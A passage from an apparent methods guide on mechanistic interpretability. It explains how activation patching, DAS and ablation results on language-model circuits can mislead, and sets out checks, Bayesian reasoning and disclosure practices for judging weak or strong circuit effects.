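Trained interventions were especially likely to use the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the gender task with any of the first three kinds present, the pathways supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of successes. In GPT-2, adding a training penalty for unnatural activity in later layers lowered the share of such successes from 98.5–100% to 4.5–4.7%, and the overall success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine signal, DAS succeeded less often, but even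 with the penalty, at least 92% of its successes still relied mainly on these three kinds of pathway.

### How often it happens without planting

The planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often, so Liu and Chen ran the clamping test on unmodified models and flagged successful interventions that scored above 1. Among successful standard interventions, including whole-activity patches and ordinary DAS, they flagged at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models and none in Qwen.

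They also searched for less natural solutions by preventing DAS from using the direction it normally finds and the main directions in which activity varies. When they excluded one main direction in Pythia-6.9B, DAS still succeeded on about a quarter to a third of the examples, depending on the task. None of those 2,232 successes was flagged. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

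Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On verb agreement, restricted DAS succeeded on only 6% of examples, but the test flagged 49 of 154 successes (32%) with one main direction excluded and 47 of 155 (30%) with four excluded. All the flagged cases came from interventions at the last token and involved normally active neurons outside their usual range, not dormant ones. Liu and Chen cannot confirm that these successes used the wrong mechanism, because the model has no planted pathway to switch off. Self-repair could also distort the clamping result.

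The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against hidden pathways that push neurons outside their range. When Liu and Chen applied the same cut-off to the planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the first three kinds of pathway but at most 2.6% for the in-range kind. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a hidden pathway through attention heads or other positions.

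### Damage that looks like necessity

An unnatural state can also make a circuit seem more necessary than it is. An ablation that disrupts the whole model will lower the score on almost any task, including the one the circuit is supposed to perform. The risk is particularly high with zero ablation.

This problem can be large. Huang chose five attention heads for their effect on copying, but on average, zeroing one of them affected addition about two thirds as much as it affected copying. In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, heads selected the same way were more specific to copying than random sets of heads (p = 0.001), so general damage does not explain every strong result.

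Ablating a circuit made of large components is particularly likely to cause general damage. Li and Subramani found that the circuits one gradient method selected in two Gemma-2 models consisted mostly of whole MLPs (93.5% and 98.5% of components). With that method, circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. When they instead built circuits from individual neurons, ablating a task's own circuit damaged that task far more than ablating another task's circuit did.

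Measuring the model's loss on unrelated text is a simple way to detect general damage. Researchers often report this loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss and rises as predictions get worse. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found that after a core set of parameters was removed, the model's activity predicted human brain activity less well. But perplexity also rose enormously, and the researchers acknowledge that general damage could explain part of the drop in brain prediction. A random ablation, and the fact that the drop occurred in the brain's language areas, make general damage less likely to be the whole explanation but do not rule it out.

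Suppose two ablations each remove 80% of a model's logit difference on a task. The first raises the loss on unrelated text from 3.00 to 3.05, which increases perplexity from about 20 to 21. The second raises the loss to 6.00, which increases perplexity to about 403. We would learn very little about the circuit from the second ablation, because a model this badly damaged would probably fail at many tasks.

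A smaller increase in loss on unrelated text is harder to judge, because the circuit may have other uses. The IOI backup heads, for example, also move names in ordinary text. The researcher can compare the circuit ablation with control ablations that raise the loss on unrelated text by the same amount. If the controls remove only 20% of the logit difference and the circuit ablation removes 80%, ablating the circuit affects the task much more than general damage would predict. The researcher can also ablate the circuit in stages. If the task score falls well before the loss on unrelated text rises, general damage is unlikely to explain the fall.

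### Checks for a strong result

Before treating a strong effect as evidence for a circuit, a researcher should make these checks:

1. **Return to natural strengths.** If the effect appears only when the edited activity leaves its range on ordinary prompts, limit the claim to what the edit can make the model do.
2. **Patch the whole component.** If patching one direction has a strong effect but patching the whole component has a weak one, look for a dormant pathway or for signals that normally cancel. In an MLP, remove the part of the direction that the output weights ignore, rescale the rest to length 1, and repeat the patch.
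3. **Test learned directions on new examples.** Train on many prompts, then test on different names, facts and sentence templates. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything earlier components contribute at that token passes through it.
4. **Clamp later activity.** Keep later neurons within the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer. Use separate prompts to measure those ranges, and plant a known pathway in a copy of the model to check that the test can detect one. Repeat the test with the version that also corrects unusual combinations.
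5. **Measure collateral damage.** Record the loss on unrelated text and the score on another task that the model can do, using log-probabilities so that small changes remain visible. Then compare the circuit with control ablations that do the same amount of general damage.

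## Reaching a verdict on a weak result

The checks for explaining a weak effect range from rereading the claim to running new circuit searches, and some are hard to interpret until others are done. A researcher can save work by starting with the easiest check and stopping once all the remaining explanations would lead to the same verdict.

### An ordered procedure

The table applies when a researcher has ablated a circuit on clean inputs and seen little change. A stand-in is any other part or circuit that can do the ablated circuit's job.

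| Check | Outcome | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the test with the claim | The claim does not predict a strong effect here | The circuit claim, still untested |
| 1. Compare the test with the claim | The claim predicts a strong effect | Every explanation |
| 2. Add prompts and matched controls | The interval still includes a loss large enough to matter | Every explanation, because the test is too noisy |
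| 2. Add prompts and matched controls | The loss is small but clearly above that of the controls | A small role, or a larger one that something hides |
| 2. Add prompts and matched controls | The loss is no larger than that of the controls | A wrong circuit, a hidden role or a poor replacement value |
| 3. Change the replacement value and the score | The effect becomes strong without general damage | The circuit claim, since the original settings hid the effect |
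| 3. Change the replacement value and the score | The effect stays weak under every reasonable setting | A wrong circuit, a small role or a role that other parts hide |
| 4. Run the other direction | Restoring the circuit brings back far more than restoring controls | Redundancy, self-repair or a pathway that only the patch activates |
| 4. Run the other direction | Restoring the circuit does little | A wrong circuit, or a role that only joint tests can reveal |
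| 5. Measure the direct effect and freeze later parts | The loss appears once later parts cannot respond | Self-repair, or later parts that normally cancel the circuit's output |
| 5. Measure the direct effect and freeze later parts | The loss stays small | Passive redundancy or a wrong circuit |
| 6. Ablate the circuit together with suspected stand-ins | The joint loss exceeds both the sum of the separate losses and the loss from control groups | A circuit that other parts can replace |
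| 6. Ablate the circuit together with suspected stand-ins | The joint loss is no larger than that from control groups | A wrong circuit, or a stand-in outside the group |
| 7. Search for alternative circuits | Another circuit works, and only ablating both destroys the behaviour | Parallel mechanisms |
| 7. Search for alternative circuits | The circuit behaves differently in isolation, or the search also finds circuits for nonsense answers | A circuit that the search created |
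| 7. Search for alternative circuits | No stand-in turns up | Most likely a wrong circuit |

If restoring the circuit on corrupted inputs has a weak effect, the researcher can ablate the circuit instead. A strong effect from ablation means that the model depends on the circuit, which in turn depends on parts the researcher left out.

Matched controls can take hundreds of runs, more than the next few checks together. They still belong near the start because they need no new code and the later checks depend on them. Finding stand-ins takes more work. The growth score in *Conditional Co-Ablation* takes 284 runs over the prompts to rank the heads of GPT-2 small. Searching for alternative circuits takes the most work, since it requires repeating discovery several times and testing every circuit found.

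While adding prompts, the researcher should look at how the effect varies between them. Barez and colleagues define behavioural coverage as the share of prompts on which the effect reaches a chosen minimum size. Suppose the logit difference before ablation is similar on all prompts, and the ablation removes half of it on one prompt in ten and nothing on the rest. The average loss is 5%, but the circuit may matter a great deal for one kind of prompt. The researcher would need to test that narrower claim on new prompts of the same kind.

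Joint ablation also needs a check for general damage. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the name movers along with the eight heads that ranked highest by growth, the KL divergence on unrelated text was 0.14. With the next eight heads in the ranking, it was 0.86. Choosing a group to ablate is also easier in the IOI circuit than it may be elsewhere, because its heads fall into groups with distinct functions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that researchers cannot assume this for other models and tasks.

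### How far a weak result should shift belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Let "responsible" mean that the intact model uses the circuit to produce the behaviour, whether or not it has stand-ins. Then

new belief = b × p ÷ (b × p + (1 − b) × q),

where b is the old belief that the circuit is responsible, p is the probability of the result if it is, and q is the probability of the result if it is not. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

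| Result | p | q | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating the circuit has a weak effect | 0.4 | 0.9 | 60% | 40% |
| Ablating it with its suspected stand-ins also has a weak effect | 0.1 | 0.9 | 40% | 7% |
| Ablating it with its suspected stand-ins has a strong effect instead | 0.9 | 0.1 | 40% | 86% |

The weak effect of ablating the circuit alone is only modest evidence because the researcher does not know whether the model has stand-ins. The value of 0.4 can be an average over both possibilities. Say there is a 40% chance that a responsible circuit has stand-ins, in which case a weak effect has a probability of 0.85, and a 60% chance that it has none, in which case the probability is 0.1:

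0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.4.

In a model known to have stand-ins for the circuit, a weak effect would lower belief only from 60% to 59%, because it is almost as likely with the right circuit as with a wrong one. Belief would fall to 14% if the model were known to have no stand-ins. Ablating the stand-ins along with the circuit removes the main reason a responsible circuit would show a weak effect, so p drops to 0.1 and belief falls sharply.

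This depends on having found the right stand-ins. If the researcher thinks the group could easily be missing one, p might be 0.5, and belief would fall only to 27%. Similarly, the strength of the evidence from a strong joint effect depends on good controls. If removing any group of that size had a 60% chance of producing a strong effect, the result would raise belief from 40% to 50% instead of 86%.

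The probabilities for each new result also depend on the earlier results. Suppose the researcher repeats the original ablation with a slightly different replacement value and again finds a weak effect. Anything that hid the circuit's role before will probably hide it again, so p might be 0.9 and q 0.95, which would lower belief only from 40% to 39%. Treating the repeat as independent evidence, with the original values of 0.4 and 0.9, would wrongly lower it to 23%.

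### Causes whose removal changes nothing

A researcher may find that a circuit was active in the intact model, but that removing it made no difference because something else performed its function. Whether the circuit then counts as a cause depends on what "cause" means. Intervention experiments usually rely on a counterfactual definition, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two situations where this definition gives the wrong answer.

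In overdetermination, several causes act together and each is enough alone. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at the same time, the bottle would still have broken with only one of the rocks, so by the counterfactual test, neither rock broke it. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had not. Passive redundancy in a network is a form of overdetermination, and Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

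Few people would conclude that Suzy's rock had no part in breaking the bottle. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) notes that in standard usage, overdetermining causes are precisely those that "fail to be necessary for the effects they contribute to". Mueller also cites the philosopher David Lewis, who held that counterfactual dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation and looked for a chain of causes instead. The name movers have such a chain, since they write nearly all of the intact model's logit difference directly to the output, so they cause its answer even though the model can produce it without them.

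Mueller's claim that simple ablation would reveal the preempting cause but not its backup is true only if the backup is imperfect. With a perfect backup, ablating either one alone leaves the output unchanged. To see that the preempting cause has an effect, the researcher has to measure its direct effect or freeze the backup.

Overdetermination is harder to detect because no part changes its activity after the ablation. Mueller recommends counting a part as a cause if ablating it weakens the behaviour or if injecting its activity produces the behaviour. Injection would identify both parts of an OR gate, but it could also identify a dormant backup. A claim about the intact model therefore needs evidence that the part is active there and that its output reaches the answer.

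It is unclear how often overdetermination occurs. In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that when an effect has several causes, their contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. Three of the documented backup heads in the IOI circuit behave this way, since their effects hardly depend on the name movers. By 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, including Mueller, considered both overdetermination and preemption likely to be frequent. They infer this from how common redundancy is in neural networks rather than from a count of cases. A researcher who attributes a weak effect to overdetermination therefore still has to demonstrate it.

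A weak effect can also come from wrongly assuming that effects always carry through a chain. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, part A may change part B, and part B may change the output, without A having any effect on the output. The claim that A influences B can therefore be right even if changing A doesn't change the output.

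Mueller suggests keeping some of these local links in a circuit. In one case, a published circuit in Pythia-70M included a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but did not show how the model computes it. Mueller used that feature's activity as the score instead of the model's output, and found a chain of earlier features that detect single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

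### When to give up the claim

Redundancy, self-repair and poor replacement values all occur, so it is easy to use them to explain away a weak result. Suppose that after the weak joint ablation in the example, the researcher suggests that other, unidentified heads compensated. If the claim now allows for any number of such heads, a weak result has a probability of about 0.9 and a strong one about 0.1, whether or not the circuit is responsible. Belief in the claim then stays at 7% after every further test, whether the result is weak or strong.

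Setting numerical thresholds in advance makes this harder. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, argues that a researcher who misses such a threshold cannot silently replace the claim with a weaker one. It credits this practice with some of its most useful findings, such as the discovery that gradient estimates of patching effects ran opposite to the measured effects near the end of training. A researcher who proposes a weaker claim after a failure has to test it on new prompts.

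Researchers also need to limit how many times they try to rescue a claim. If each test of a wrong group has a 5% chance of a false positive, a researcher who independently tests ten wrong groups has about a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Asiaee recommends either dividing the accepted error rate among the candidates, which gives 0.5% each here, or stating that the reported intervals are optimistic because the researcher selected the best result. The simplest rule is to list the groups and the budget before the first joint ablation.

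Which outcome should end a claim depends on what it asserts:

- **The model needs the circuit.** This claim ends when the interval excludes every loss large enough to matter, provided that the same kind of ablation destroys the behaviour when applied to the whole network. Finding a stand-in explains the failure but does not reverse it.
- **The circuit is sufficient.** The claim ends if the circuit alone fails on new prompts of the kind it is meant to cover. If it succeeds but matched random sets do equally well, the claim is true but uninformative.
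- **The intact model uses the circuit.** The claim should end if neither restoring the circuit nor ablating it with all the listed stand-ins has a larger effect than the controls. It should also end if the isolated circuit follows a shortcut on prompts where the full model does not.

If the budget runs out before the evidence reaches the threshold, Asiaee's procedure returns "not certified". This result leaves the claim open, because the true value may still meet the threshold.

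### Wording the verdict

Barez and colleagues observe that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at the same time. Mixed verdicts are therefore normal, and the researcher has to choose the one the evidence supports.

| Verdict | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Sufficient but not necessary | The circuit reproduces the behaviour alone, but ablating it has little effect |
| Active but replaceable | The circuit contributes in the intact model, and freezing or joint ablation reveals stand-ins |
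| One of several mechanisms | Two circuits each work alone and behave as they do in the intact model, and only ablating both destroys the behaviour |
| Needed but incomplete | Ablation has a strong effect, but restoring the circuit alone does not bring the behaviour back |
| Minor contributor | The loss is small but clearly above that of the controls, with no sign of stand-ins |
| Able to produce the behaviour, but not shown to do so normally | The effect appears only in isolation or under unusually strong edits |
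| Undecided | The interval includes both no effect and a loss that matters, or important checks are missing |
| Not supported | The predicted effects failed to appear in tests precise enough to detect them, including joint ablation |

"Sufficient but not necessary" describes only two test results. It does not establish that the intact model uses the circuit, because a circuit created by the search can give the same results. "Active but replaceable" is a stronger verdict and needs the additional evidence in the table. If the effect becomes strong with a better replacement value or score, the researcher can return to the original claim and report both results.

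Small differences in wording can make a limited result sound like a much larger one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. Readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported, typically because of verbs such as "encodes" or the phrase "the circuit", which suggests that no other exists. Joshi and colleagues treat these as possible mismatches because some of the wording is a convention of the field.

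They also class necessity as a counterfactual claim about a particular input, and consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a single ablation in a deterministic network, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the circuit. But their related point, that the claim must specify what stays fixed, matters a great deal. For example, ablating the name movers does more damage if the researcher freezes the backup heads than if those heads can respond. Both results are correct, but only the second includes the backup heads' response.

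A suitable verdict on the name movers would be: "On templated IOI prompts, three heads write most of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. Ablating them has little effect because later components compensate, so they are active but replaceable." This limits the claim to one model and one kind of prompt, and explains the weak effect without claiming that the heads are necessary.

### What to disclose

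Choices that look like technical details can change the verdict. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared many defensible ways of analysing the same model on the same task. The circuit claims differed in 73% of pairs of analyses, far above the 20% threshold the study had set in advance. The most common claim, from 41% of the analyses, attributed the behaviour to a distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, to a sparse circuit in the late layers. Even when a claim had only two possible answers, the answers differed in 39.5% of pairs.

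The strength of the intervention can matter just as much. Asiaee tested a reduced version of an image classifier that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test replaced the activity of randomly chosen units with their activity on another image. The reduced and original networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A reader who sees only one of these figures cannot tell how far the agreement extends.

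Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should also state the assumptions that connect a measured effect to a causal claim. Researchers who use activation patching assume, among other things, that the circuit contains all the relevant pathways and that the patch does not activate a dormant one. Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found none with a section on such assumptions or a test that could have shown one to be false.

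The ten papers were not a random sample, and only one person coded them. A larger audit found no such section in any of 30 papers, but it is weaker evidence because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details. Lin and Liu are also too hard on the IOI study when they write that it never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways. Its completeness test checks for such pathways, although it cannot detect dormant ones that a patch activates.

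*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for claims about minimal circuits, in which an item counts as unmet if the evidence is missing or unclear. In one example, an explanation has good evidence for sufficiency and necessity but none on whether the circuit stays the same across random seeds or when the search breaks ties differently. A reader should apply the same rule to weak results and not assume that the researcher ran unreported checks.

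Ratios should be reported with the underlying effect sizes, because an ablation that does almost nothing can still produce a high ratio. Barez and colleagues measure specificity by dividing the size of the effect on the target behaviour by the total across all the behaviours tested, including the target. Effects of 2.0 on the target and 0.5 on one control behaviour give a specificity of 0.8, and so do effects of 0.02 and 0.005.

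A report on a weak result should disclose:

- the claim, the model and the prompts it covers, and whether the claim is causal;
- the parts and token positions ablated, the replacement value, the direction and the formula for the score, with the results for any alternatives tried;
- the predictions and thresholds set in advance, and every change made after seeing results;
- the number of prompts, the confidence interval, the spread between prompts and the way the researcher drew the control sets;
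- whether the circuit stays the same across random seeds and samples of prompts;
- every group ablated and every search run, including those that found nothing;
- the main assumptions, with a finding that would count against each;
- the explanations that remain, and the cheapest test that would separate them.
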